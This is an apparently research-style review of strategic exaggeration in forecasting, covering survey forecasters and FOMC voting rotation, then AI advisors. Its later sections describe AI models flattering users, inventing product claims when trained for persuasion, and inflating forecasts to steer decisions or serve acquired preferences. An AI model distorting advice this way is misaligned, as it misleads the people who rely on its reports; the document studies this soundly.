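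Gemmi and Valchev's model implies that forecasters disagree far less than surveys suggest, and that honest reporting would cut the variance of growth forecasts across forecasters by more than half. Honest reporting would also make the average forecast worse, raising its mean squared error from 0.78 to 1.14. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so the average of their forecasts gives it too much weight. When they exaggerate their private information, the average gives that information more weight, and many of the individual errors cancel out. However, these figures depend on the assumption that forecasters' true beliefs are rational, so what the model treats as strategy might be overconfidence.

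In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas use the same American survey to argue that forecasters are overconfident. Forecasters in the survey also estimate the probability that inflation will fall within various ranges. The 95% ranges that the researchers derived from these estimates contained the outcome only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. Strategic exaggeration could explain some of this shortfall, because it would shift the ranges away from what forecasters really expect. But by our calculation, exaggeration as large as in the *Business Week* estimate would lower the figure only from 95% to about 93%, so the forecasters do seem to have been overconfident.

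Another of their results also supports overconfidence as the explanation. If forecasters exaggerate to attract clients, those at financial firms should probably do it more than those elsewhere. Yet both groups over-revised their inflation forecasts by almost exactly the same amount. Economists at other companies may also enjoy publicity, but the two groups' incentives are unlikely to match so closely.

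Broer and Kohlhas also argue that simple contest models can't explain how forecasters use public information. A contestant overweights her private signal but has no reason to misuse the public information she combines with it, so her errors should be unrelated to public news. In the survey, inflation forecasters overreacted to some public figures, such as past inflation, and underreacted to others, such as the unemployment rate. Broer and Kohlhas can explain this mixture if forecasters also think their information is better than other people's. But their evidence for that belief comes from managers of firms in New Zealand, who may differ from professional forecasters.

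The two teams even disagree about whether forecasters overreact or underreact to the previous consensus. Broer and Kohlhas relate forecasters' errors to the level of that consensus and find overreaction for inflation. Gemmi and Valchev relate the errors to the gap between the consensus and each forecaster's own previous forecast, and consistently find underreaction. They argue that the gap is the right measure because a consensus of 3% is news to someone who had predicted 2% but not to someone who had already predicted 3%. That is a persuasive case for how to measure the reaction, but it doesn't establish the motive, because a forecaster who thinks poorly of her colleagues would also neglect their consensus.

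Forecasters may also misjudge one another. *Peer influence in macroeconomic predictions* finds that economists in a Bloomberg survey overreact to their peers' recent errors on other economic variables and underreact to their own, a pattern it describes as consistent with behavioral models.

The evidence that forecasters respond to rewards in general is clearer. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied questions about when an event, such as a recession, will happen. If organizers score forecasts only after the event, a forecaster who prefers to be rewarded sooner has a reason to overstate the chance that it will happen early. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behavior in data from a forecasting tournament. Overconfidence alone wouldn't explain why forecasters responded to the timing of the reward. But this incentive differs from the wish to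 stand out, so the result shows only that some forecasters will distort their forecasts when they benefit from doing so.

An experiment could get closer to the motive. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) designed one for German financial experts who predict economic growth. They tell each member of a randomly chosen group what share of forecasters made a lower prediction than hers last time. An honest forecaster who learns that 90% of her colleagues were below her should probably move down, because they may know something she doesn't. An overconfident forecaster would move less, but so would one who wanted to stand out, so a smaller move wouldn't distinguish between them.

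To distinguish deliberate exaggeration from overconfidence, researchers would have to vary the reward. They could promise some forecasters a public ranking that names only the winner, and pay others privately under a proper scoring rule. Forecasters who were overconfident or used different models would make the same forecasts under either reward. Those who exaggerated to win would move closer to the consensus when paid only for accuracy.

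## Do central bankers without a vote exaggerate their forecasts?

Each January, four regional Federal Reserve Bank presidents gain a vote on American interest rates and four others lose theirs, regardless of their opinions. Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022) explain in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions* that eleven of the twelve Reserve Banks belong to four groups with one seat each, and that the banks in a group take turns in an order that has not changed since 1943.

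A president who loses her vote still has the same staff and sources, and probably any overconfidence or unusual model of the economy she had before. If her forecasts move further from the consensus in the years when she can't vote, losing the vote is therefore a likely reason.

The influence motive predicts that hawks, the presidents who favor higher interest rates, will forecast more inflation than they expect, and that doves, who favor lower rates, will forecast less. Losing a vote could increase or reduce this exaggeration. A president with a vote can press for higher rates by voting for them, so she has less need to exaggerate her forecast. But colleagues may pay less attention to a president without a vote, and in our earlier formula an advisor with almost no influence hardly distorts her forecast.

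### Hawks forecast high, doves forecast low

In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) used individual forecasts from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) that the Federal Reserve had only recently released. The Fed waits ten years before releasing forecasts with names attached, so the data available at the time began in 1992 and covered less than a decade. Tillmann found that non-voters who favored tighter policy forecast more inflation than the consensus, while those who favored looser policy forecast less. Voters stayed in line with the consensus, according to Ehrmann and colleagues' summary of his results. He concluded that non-voters use their forecasts to influence policy.

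His argument depends on the comparison with voters. Hawks would be expected to forecast more inflation than doves even if everyone were honest, because someone who expects high inflation has a good reason to want higher rates. But honest hawks should forecast more inflation whether or not they have a vote that year.

In *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, Rülke and Tillmann (2010) applied a test that Bernhardt and colleagues devised for financial analysts. They found strong evidence of exaggeration in the committee's inflation forecasts, especially among non-voters. Opposing biases among hawks and doves would produce this pattern, because the test cancels out a shared bias but not opposing ones. If half the officials in the running example added 0.3 to an honest forecast and the other half subtracted 0.3, the test statistic S would rise from 0.50 to about 0.55.

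Rülke and Tillmann did not find the same pattern in forecasts of growth or unemployment. This counts slightly against the influence motive, because a hawk could also argue for higher rates by forecasting very low unemployment. Perhaps officials think inflation forecasts are more persuasive.

A gap between voters' and non-voters' forecasts doesn't show which group is distorting them. Non-voters might be reporting honestly while voters stay close to the consensus to keep their forecasts consistent with the policy they voted for. Nakazono argues in *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* (2013) that both groups distort their forecasts. He found that the governors' forecasts largely agree with the committee's previous consensus, while the presidents' forecasts move aggressively away from it. In his view, governors want to show Congress forecasts that fit the committee's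 policy, and presidents want to influence the decision.

However, Nakazono compares governors with presidents, and five of the twelve presidents have a vote at any given time. The two groups also differ in ways other than voting, since governors work together in Washington while presidents run separate banks and answer to local boards of directors. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members’ key macroeconomic forecasts*, found that between 1992 and 2004 governors forecast 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points less inflation than presidents, after allowing for other factors. That gap is large for this committee, whose members' inflation forecasts typically differed from the average by about 0.2 points.

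Eichler and Lähner also measured how closely presidents' forecasts followed conditions in their own districts. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in her district, a non-voting president's inflation forecast was 0.118 points lower relative to the committee's average, compared with 0.089 points for a voting president. The difference of 0.03 is only about as large as the standard error of either estimate, though they call the non-voters' regional bias "much more pronounced". Unemployment forecasts show no clear difference between voters and non-voters.

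Even if the difference is real, it may not be deliberate exaggeration. Eichler and Lähner suggest that non-voters emphasize regional information because supplying it is their main job at the meeting. A president may also sincerely believe that her district shows where the country is heading.

Presidents might also aim their forecasts at their boards of directors. Their unemployment forecasts followed local unemployment about three times as closely in the year before the boards decided whether to reappoint them. Eichler and Lähner interpret this as lobbying for reappointment, but it is hard to see how that would work, because the directors could not look up a president's forecast until ten years later.

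### The same president with and without a vote

Because votes rotate, researchers can compare each president's voting years with her nonvoting years. Ehrmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies of voting status, including Tillmann's, instead compared presidents who had a vote with those who did not. Most banks vote only one year in three, so in a short sample a gap between the two groups could arise because a few outspoken hawks happened not to have a vote.

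Marquez and Kalfa (2021), in *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members*, come closer to the right comparison. They used 865 forecasts from 1992 to 2007 and allowed each Reserve Bank to have its own typical level. Because governors always vote, the estimated effect of voting depends on how a bank's forecasts change as its vote comes and goes. Having a vote raised inflation forecasts by 0.018 points, with a standard error of 0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The paper's abstract nevertheless lists voting status among the factors related to disagreement.)

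Marquez and Kalfa say this result does not support Tillmann or Nakazono. But they tested only whether voting shifts forecasts up or down on average, and Tillmann's hawks and doves move in opposite directions. Suppose that one hawk and one dove exaggerate only when they have no vote:

| Forecast relative to the consensus | With a vote | Without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dove | −0.1 | −0.3 |
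| Average | 0 | 0 |

Both are exaggerating by 0.2 points, and a test of the average would find nothing.

Upward exaggeration by hawks and downward exaggeration by doves would cancel out less if most presidents were hawks, and research on dissenting votes suggests that presidents are more hawkish than governors. Exaggeration should then make non-voters' inflation forecasts higher on average. Eichler and Lähner found instead that voting presidents forecast 0.035 points more inflation than non-voting presidents. They also cite Sheng (2015), who found no difference between the two groups. These results are only weak evidence against the influence motive, because none of these researchers checked whether individual hawks raise their forecasts and individual doves lower theirs when they lose their votes.

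### Forecasts depend on the policy they assume

Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, argues that hawks could forecast higher inflation without exaggerating, because of the interest rate they assume. He notes that members submitted their final forecasts after voting on rates. Suppose everyone wants 2% inflation. The majority thinks an interest rate of 5% will achieve it, but a hawk thinks it will take 5.25%. The committee chooses 5%. The majority then forecasts 2% inflation, and the hawk honestly forecasts higher inflation.

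Schultefrankenfeld matched fourteen years of forecasts, from 1992 to 2005, with members' votes over the preceding half-year. Members who had voted for higher rates than the majority forecast higher inflation and, to a lesser extent, lower unemployment. If a member had voted throughout the half-year for a rate a quarter point above the majority's, her inflation forecasts for both one and three quarters ahead were typically more than a quarter point above the committee's most common forecast.

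That effect is too large for his explanation. Interest rates affect inflation slowly, so a quarter-point difference in the rate could hardly change inflation by a quarter point within nine months. More likely, the dissenters already expected more inflation and wanted higher rates because of it. They could have been honest, but we would see the same link if they had exaggerated to support their case, so the link doesn't show whether they did.

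Schultefrankenfeld then looked for exaggeration in how members revised their forecasts between February and July. He had 124 pairs of forecasts, and in 26 of them the member had started or stopped dissenting in between. Members whose voting status stayed the same raised their inflation forecasts by 0.18 points for each point they added to their preferred interest rate. Those who switched barely changed their inflation forecasts. He concludes that switchers moderate their forecasts, perhaps to avoid drawing more attention.

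This is a weak test of exaggeration. A member who overstated inflation by half a point in both February and July would have no reason to revise her forecast. The test also reflects the committee more than its dissenters, because most of the change in a member's preferred rate is a change everybody voted for. For example, the committee raised rates by a full point between February and July 1994, while Schultefrankenfeld assumes that dissenters who named no figure wanted a quarter point. The switchers may simply have been concentrated in years when inflation forecasts and interest rates were less closely connected.

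The sample also excludes members who had not voted at all in the previous half-year, so it cannot show how non-voters behave. His explanation could still apply to them. A hawk without a vote is much like a hawk who has been outvoted, because both think that an interest rate of 5% is too low and both honestly forecast more than 2% inflation. But a hawk who votes with the majority for the sake of unity also thinks the rate is too low, so she should forecast more than 2% as well. Having a vote could explain the gap that Tillmann found only if it brought the interest rate noticeably closer to what the voter wants, which one vote in twelve seldom does.

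The committee's instruction to assume whatever policy one thinks appropriate makes exaggeration harder to detect. The instruction was a loose convention in the 1990s and, according to Marquez and Kalfa, became a formal directive in 2007. A hawk who follows it assumes a higher interest rate than her colleagues do, so she should forecast lower inflation. Suppose she and a colleague who favors the current rate both expect 3% inflation at that rate, and the increase she favors would lower it to 2.9%. If she exaggerates her honest forecast of 2.9% by 0.1 percentage points, she will submit the same forecast as her colleague and look neutral. Different policy assumptions can therefore hide exaggeration, as well as make honest forecasts look exaggerated.

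### Would exaggerating work?

A non-voter would gain little by exaggerating if nobody acted on her forecast. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) measured influence directly. They recorded the interest rate each participant wanted from the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. The committee's decision moved almost one for one with the Chair's preference, much less with other voters' preferences, and least with non-voters' preferences.

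Part of the Chair's apparent power may come from skill at proposing what the committee will accept. Even so, a non-voter evidently has a small decision weight. Under our formula, she could therefore exaggerate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much she minds submitting a forecast she doesn't believe.

Howes and colleagues also found that members who dissented had less influence at later meetings. A voter who disagrees with the majority might therefore vote with them and express her disagreement through her forecast. If so, voters would have a reason to exaggerate too, and comparing them with non-voters would understate how much non-voters exaggerate.

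To change the decision by exaggerating, a non-voter would also need colleagues who respond to forecasts. In *FOMC forecasts and monetary policy deliberations*, Ellis and Liu (2016) found that other members' forecasts influenced the policy preferences of only the voting Reserve Bank presidents. These presidents hold five of the twelve votes, and the Chair is not one of them. Suppose a non-voter added one percentage point to her inflation forecast, these presidents then wanted interest rates 0.2 points higher, and a fifth of that increase reached the final decision. Her exaggeration would have raised rates by 0.04 points.

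Also, if members settle their forecasts after the vote, an exaggerated forecast can influence only later meetings. Eichler and Lähner describe members as preparing their forecasts before the meeting, so colleagues may have heard the numbers before voting, but it is unclear how often they did.

An official without a vote might hope to influence investors and the press instead, but the way the committee publishes its forecasts makes that difficult. In the period these researchers studied, it published the full range of forecasts and a "central tendency", which normally left out the three highest and the three lowest. An official whose forecast was already among the three highest could raise it by any amount without affecting the central tendency. The median, which the committee publishes now, also doesn't change when a forecast above it rises. The full range is easier to widen, but readers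 can't tell whose forecast widened it.

A president without a vote can also argue openly to the committee for the policy she wants, so she has less need to hint at it with an inflation forecast. Ehrmann and colleagues cite Meade (2005), who found that non-voting presidents voiced disagreement with Chairman Alan Greenspan's interest rate proposals more than voting presidents did.

Ehrmann and colleagues tested whether presidents make up for a missing vote by speaking out more. They examined speeches and meeting remarks from 1994 to 2013, focusing on how strongly presidents responded when unemployment in their districts differed from the national rate. Presidents generally responded more in the years when they had a vote. The researchers suggest that a vote motivates presidents to prepare and argue their case because their efforts are more likely to succeed.

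This is the best use of the voting rotation so far, but it is about speeches, which take far more work than adding half a point to a forecast. A president could put less work into speeches in her non-voting years and still exaggerate her forecasts.

The finding suggests another explanation for non-voters' scattered forecasts. If presidents prepare less thoroughly when they have no vote, their forecasts will contain more random error, which can be mistaken for exaggeration, as it can among currency forecasters. That could explain Rülke and Tillmann's result, but it would not explain why non-voting hawks forecast too high and non-voting doves too low.

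Tillmann has also proposed a different motive for some of the same officials' behavior. In *Reputation and Forecast Revisions* (2011), he studied how members revised their forecasts between 1992 and 2000. They tended to change their forecasts too much in February, when the outcome was still far off, and too little in July. For inflation, both tendencies were often strongest among non-voters. He attributes this to a reputation motive, in which officials make bold changes while uncertainty is high enough to excuse a mistake and become cautious as the outcome approaches. Careless February forecasts could explain the excessive changes in February but not the insufficient ones in July. The influence motive doesn't obviously explain either, since an official who wants higher rates has no reason to exaggerate more in February than in July.

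### What newer data could show

Since 2012, officials have also submitted the interest rate they consider appropriate, and the committee publishes these rates as anonymous dots on a chart. A hawk can now call for higher rates directly, so she has less reason to exaggerate her inflation forecast. If non-voters exaggerated in the 1990s to gain influence, the gap between their forecasts and those of voters should have narrowed after 2012. Under the ten-year rule, researchers should by now have several years of named forecasts to test this.

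Researchers studying the newer forecasts have mostly asked other questions. Arai (2020), in *The FOMC’s New Individual Economic Projections and Macroeconomic Theories*, studied officials' projections from 2007 to 2014 and found that those who expected faster growth also expected lower unemployment, as standard theory predicts. This suggests that the officials' economic reasoning was sound, but not necessarily that their forecasts were honest, because an official who wanted to make a convincing case for higher rates would overstate growth and understate unemployment.

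As far as Schultefrankenfeld could establish, the Federal Reserve is the only central bank whose published records let researchers match named members' forecasts with their votes. The European Central Bank also rotates votes, but it does not publish forecasts by individual members of its Governing Council.

The evidence for an influence motive therefore comes from one committee, and mostly from the 1990s. Tillmann's finding is the most persuasive evidence, because random error and a general tendency to stand out would not make hawks and doves err in opposite directions. But the finding rests on comparing different people, and later studies that should have detected a similar effect mostly did not. It seems plausible that some non-voters shade their forecasts to influence policy, probably by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. A convincing test would follow individual hawks and doves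 through several turns of the rotation, and check whether their forecasts move apart each time they lose their votes and back together when they regain them.

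## How could an AI advisor come to have these incentives?

A Reserve Bank president may want a vote, a promotion or the respect of her colleagues. An AI model has no career, but its incentives can come from training, in which developers reward some outputs over others, and from the choices developers and their customers make about which models to keep. They can also come from the instructions of companies that deploy the model. Training may also give a model preferences about outcomes that nobody intended.

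If training rewards exaggerated reports, the trained model will tend to exaggerate, whether or not it plans anything.

### Approval from raters and users

A chatbot trained on people's choices between two answers is in much the same position as Prendergast's yes man, who reports what he thinks his boss believes. It will learn to match raters' opinions if it can infer them, and if raters favor answers they agree with and don't check those answers carefully. Users often state their opinion in the question, which makes it easy to infer. When they don't, the best guess is the common view, so the same training would pull the chatbot's answers toward the consensus.

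Raters need only a slight taste for agreement. Suppose they choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time and the one that disagrees 40% of the time. The usual method turns those odds into a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. With β = 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time will agree 98% of the time. The same arithmetic works in favor of accuracy if raters prefer the accurate answer by 60 to 40.

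Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behavior. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

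### Leaderboards, prizes and customers

People will rely on AI forecasters because the best ones now score close to professionals in public competitions. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are AI systems that outside developers build and enter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually. Most bots are also much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

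Other comparisons suggest the same. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament also open to people.

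Decision-makers will sensibly give more weight to forecasts this good. Under our earlier formula, the extra weight removes a well-meaning advisor's reason to exaggerate but lets an advisor that wants a different decision get nearly all of what it wants.

Competition can also shape the forecasts themselves. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, bot developers compete for shares of $175,000 in prizes a year. The developers are the ones who want to win, and they can enter a bold version of a bot instead of a cautious one. They have more reason to do so if most of the money goes to the winner.

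Exaggeration can spread even if no developer intends it. Suppose a developer tests a great many versions of a model on one question, using the precisions from the running example, and each version has its own private signal. Half the versions report their beliefs honestly, and the other half exaggerate by reporting their raw signals, which doubles their expected squared error. If the developer keeps the version closest to the outcome, it will be an exaggerating version about 45% of the time. If the outcome is two points from the consensus, that rises to 79%. Averaging scores over many unrelated questions would favor the honest versions.

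*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, shows why it matters whether the reward goes to the best forecaster or to any credible one. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price the benchmark had shown them, and none demonstrably beat it. An entrant that resubmitted the price would therefore have outscored 84% of the field. A customer who only wanted a respectable record might choose such a copier. The copier would be conforming if it had useful information and left it out. In a contest for first place, it would lose to an entrant that departed from the price and did well, whether through skill or luck.

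Customers often have to choose a model before anyone knows the outcome, and so does software that routes each question to one of several models. If they judge a forecast by how plausible it looks, they reward something like a reputation, and models that stay close to the expected answer will get more of the work. This pressure disappears if they choose by past scores on a proper scoring rule, over enough questions to tell skill from luck.

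### Rewards for what the listener does

A developer who rewards a model whenever a customer buys something gives it an influence motive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this kind of training affects honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories.

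For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages from the same source text. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou then tried the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. The second version gave these results:

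| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements increased from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged unsafe behavior also increased, though it stayed below 2%.

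Some of these increases are tiny. Qwen went from about 9 misleading sales pitches in 1,024 to about 13. The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger, so the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% appears as 188.6% more disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen, which was trained with the other method. In that Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2%.

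The gain in persuasiveness seems real. In El and Zou's study, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 paired comparisons, almost exactly its win rate with simulated readers. But the training may also have improved the writing, so this result doesn't show that the false claims made the pitches more persuasive.

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. The trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", which appeared nowhere in the product description. The simulated readers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that this detail was made up. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

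The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers only by traits such as age, education and income, training still made the models more persuasive and increased misleading sales pitches and populism, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not increase on average. In the main experiment, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Rewarding influence therefore encourages false claims only where they persuade the audience and training does not penalize them.

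This method is close to ordinary preference training, since both teach a model to produce whichever message people choose. But raters in preference training are supposed to pick the better answer, while customers here only decide what to buy.

### Instructions and acquired preferences

A company can create an influence motive with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Recommend the premium plan whenever you can." This corresponds to b in our formula, the gap between the decision the advisor aims for and the one its belief supports. The instruction will distort the advice if the model prioritizes it over its training to be honest. This is the easiest incentive to study, because an experimenter only has to change the instruction.

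A model might also prefer some outcomes to others without any instruction or any reward for changing decisions. Suppose developers train a model to show concern for workers' wellbeing, and a manager later asks it how late a product will ship. The model expects a delay of four weeks. If it reports six, the manager will hire contractors, and if it reports four, she will ask her staff to work weekends. The model's concern for the staff gives it the same reason to exaggerate that a hawkish official has.

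For a model to exaggerate a forecast, its preference has to carry over to forecasting from the conversations where the model acquired it. The model also has to represent how its answer will affect the decision, and its honesty training has to be too weak to prevent the exaggeration. That training works like λ in our formula, the penalty for reporting something the model doesn't believe.

Even a well-intentioned model might not report honestly. If it predicts that its user will underrate its forecast, it has the same incentive to exaggerate as the official who reported 7.5% to make her colleagues take 3% seriously.

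An acquired preference is also harder to rule out than the other incentives. An auditor can read a model's instructions and look up what its developers rewarded, but may still not learn what the model came to prefer.

### AI systems that advise other AI systems

An advisor can rarely be sure how much weight a person will give its report, but a program may use the same weight every time, so the advisor could learn it.

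Suppose a scheduling system plans for the average of a forecasting model's report and the usual delay of two weeks. The forecasting model expects a delay of six weeks. If it reports six, the system plans for four. If developers reward the model whenever the plan matches the actual delay, it will learn by trial and error to report ten, and the system will then correctly plan for six. But a manager who reads the forecast will expect a ten-week delay. If an engineer later sets the system to use only the forecast, it will plan for ten weeks too.

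This requires a scheduler that stays the same for long enough and a training reward that depends on the scheduler's plans. If the scheduler also learns, the outcome is harder to predict. Condorelli and Furlan simulated that situation in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), using two simple programs that played a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The right decision took one of six values between 0 and 1. One program was given the value and sent a message to the other, which chose the decision. Each kept a table of how well its past choices had worked and gradually experimented less.

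In a thousand runs at each level of bias, the programs always settled into stable behavior, usually an equilibrium. The messages conveyed less information as the sender's bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they carried as much information as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. The programs had no built-in knowledge of game theory, but their behavior roughly matched what Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. When low values were more likely than high ones, however, the receiver did worse on average than if it had ignored the messages, and Condorelli and Furlan could not convincingly explain why.

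Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning sender but gave it a more capable listener, which always knows the sender's current habits and responds to them as well as possible. They found that the sender can learn to exaggerate even when sender and listener share a goal.

The incentive to exaggerate comes from the sender's experimentation. Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be any of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender reports the truth 90% of the time and experiments the other 10% by picking a message at random. A listener who hears "0.90" should choose 0.86, because the message may be random and the average value is 0.5. If the right decision really is 0.90, the sender would do better to say "0.95", which leads the listener to choose 0.905. Like the well-meaning official, the sender exaggerates to correct for the listener's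 discounting. Near the ends of the scale, the sender runs out of more extreme messages, so several values share one.

The resulting loss was small. In simulations with 21 values, the learned messages delivered between 98% and 99.7% of the benefit of complete honesty, whether the sender started out truthful or uninformative. The sender never became completely honest in these runs, even though both programs would have gained from it. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the experimentation much more slowly, the sender nearly always became completely honest.

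When the sender's and listener's goals conflicted, the sender never settled on a fixed way of using its messages. Calvano and colleagues prove that, unless the bias is very small, this kind of learning cannot end in any of the equilibria that Crawford and Sobel described. In the simulations, the sender kept inflating its messages and the listener kept reinterpreting them. The sender began using the messages for slightly higher values to report low ones, and then moved those higher values to higher messages in turn. The lowest message fell out of use and lost its meaning until the sender began using it for values near the middle, and the cycle continued. Only the highest values continued to share the same messages.

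Both programs nevertheless did better than in the best equilibrium, because the listener could always interpret the current code. Someone reading a log of the messages would not know the code and could easily misunderstand them. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a listener would also get less information if it learned more slowly than the sender.

Small differences in how programs learn determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's programs both learned by trial and error and eventually stopped experimenting, while Calvano and colleagues' sender never stopped completely and faced a listener that adjusted at once. Both studies used lookup tables, whereas language models start with the ordinary meanings of words, which may make their messages easier to follow. When Calvano and colleagues added some listeners who took messages literally, or a small cost for departing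 from literal meaning, the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary.

### Where the comparison with human advisors fails

A model trained only on a proper score, for events it can't affect, has none of the three motives. Suppose developers train a weather model to improve its average Brier score. The score doesn't depend on rivals' forecasts or on anyone's opinion of the model, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most accurate probabilities it can produce.

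Few AI advisors have such a simple history. A chatbot that forecasts well has usually also learned from people's ratings, and its developers may have chosen it because it topped a leaderboard. A second reward for the same report can undo the effect of a proper score. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that an agent has a reason to inflate its forecast if the forecast also determines whether it gets permission to act.

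Trained models also adapt less readily than people when incentives change. A Reserve Bank president who loses her vote in January can submit a different kind of forecast at the next meeting. A model usually stays fixed once training ends, so one that learned to exaggerate to sell electronics may go on exaggerating when a hospital uses it, even though exaggeration is no longer rewarded. It may also ignore a strong incentive that was absent from its training. Testing whether a training reward caused a distortion therefore means retraining the model with a different reward. This is expensive, but an experimenter who controls the training can change the reward more cleanly than anyone could change the incentives in a person's career.

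Economic models assume that advisors do the best they can given how others will respond. But training only reinforces what has worked so far, and it may stop long before the advisor finds the best available strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models a payoff that favored higher decisions, the models typically announced the true value plus their bias. This strategy can't be an equilibrium, and it gains the models nothing against a listener who knows the bias and subtracts it.

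## Do current language models distort the advice they give?

Language models distort their advice when someone gives them a payoff for doing so, and in several experiments they did so without one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which models played the advisor in Crawford and Sobel's game. In each round, the researchers told a model its bias and the right decision, a number between 0 and 1, and the model sent the listener one short message. The team tested eight models at five levels of bias, from 0 to 0.12, and logged 39,569 calls.

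With no bias, the models reported the exact truth. With a bias, they typically added it to the truth, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.42 when the right decision was 0.30. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

The messages were far more informative than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. The next table gives their informativeness on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the exact value). The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

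| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The listener in this experiment was a statistical procedure that the researchers had fitted to the models' own messages, so it in effect subtracted their exaggeration. The exaggeration would have helped the models with a listener who took it literally. Vagueness would have been worse for the models than exaggeration, because the procedure could correct a constant bias but couldn't recover what a vague message left out. The models' precision therefore doesn't show that they would stay precise where vagueness helped them, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

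The distortion is strategic in the sense used here, because it disappeared when the payoff changed. It may not have been a lie, though, because most of the messages were bare numbers, and "0.42" could be a false claim about the right decision or a request for the decision that the payoff favored. At a bias of 0.01, nearly every report included the bias, even though a third of them came after an instruction that stressed honest communication. If the models treated the number as a request, including the bias would not conflict with that instruction. Sellers and negotiators often open with the figure they want, so the models may also have learned to do this from human text.

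### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With that hint, these four named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5%.

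To check whether the hint had simply prompted the models to recite a textbook formula, the researchers gave them a number of intervals that was too high by two, which no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 named correct intervals in 65% to 80% of messages with the right hint, but in at most 2% with the wrong one. It usually followed the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". At least one model therefore seems able to use the true equilibrium despite a wrong hint, though it could be recalling the solution instead of deriving it. None of the models used the equilibrium without a hint.

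An error in decoding the messages at first hid these results. The original procedure took the first number in each message and put all the numbers on one scale, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At the lowest bias, GPT-5.5 described the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. Under the original procedure, the model appeared to use only two intervals, and its messages scored 0.17 on the information scale. After the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. A company could make the same mistake if it connects two AI systems with software that extracts the first number from a reply.

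Because the model is told about the bias, the experiment resembles a shop instructing its chatbot to sell the premium plan. It shows how models act on an interest someone has assigned to them, but not whether they have acquired interests of their own.

### When an estimate triggers a decision

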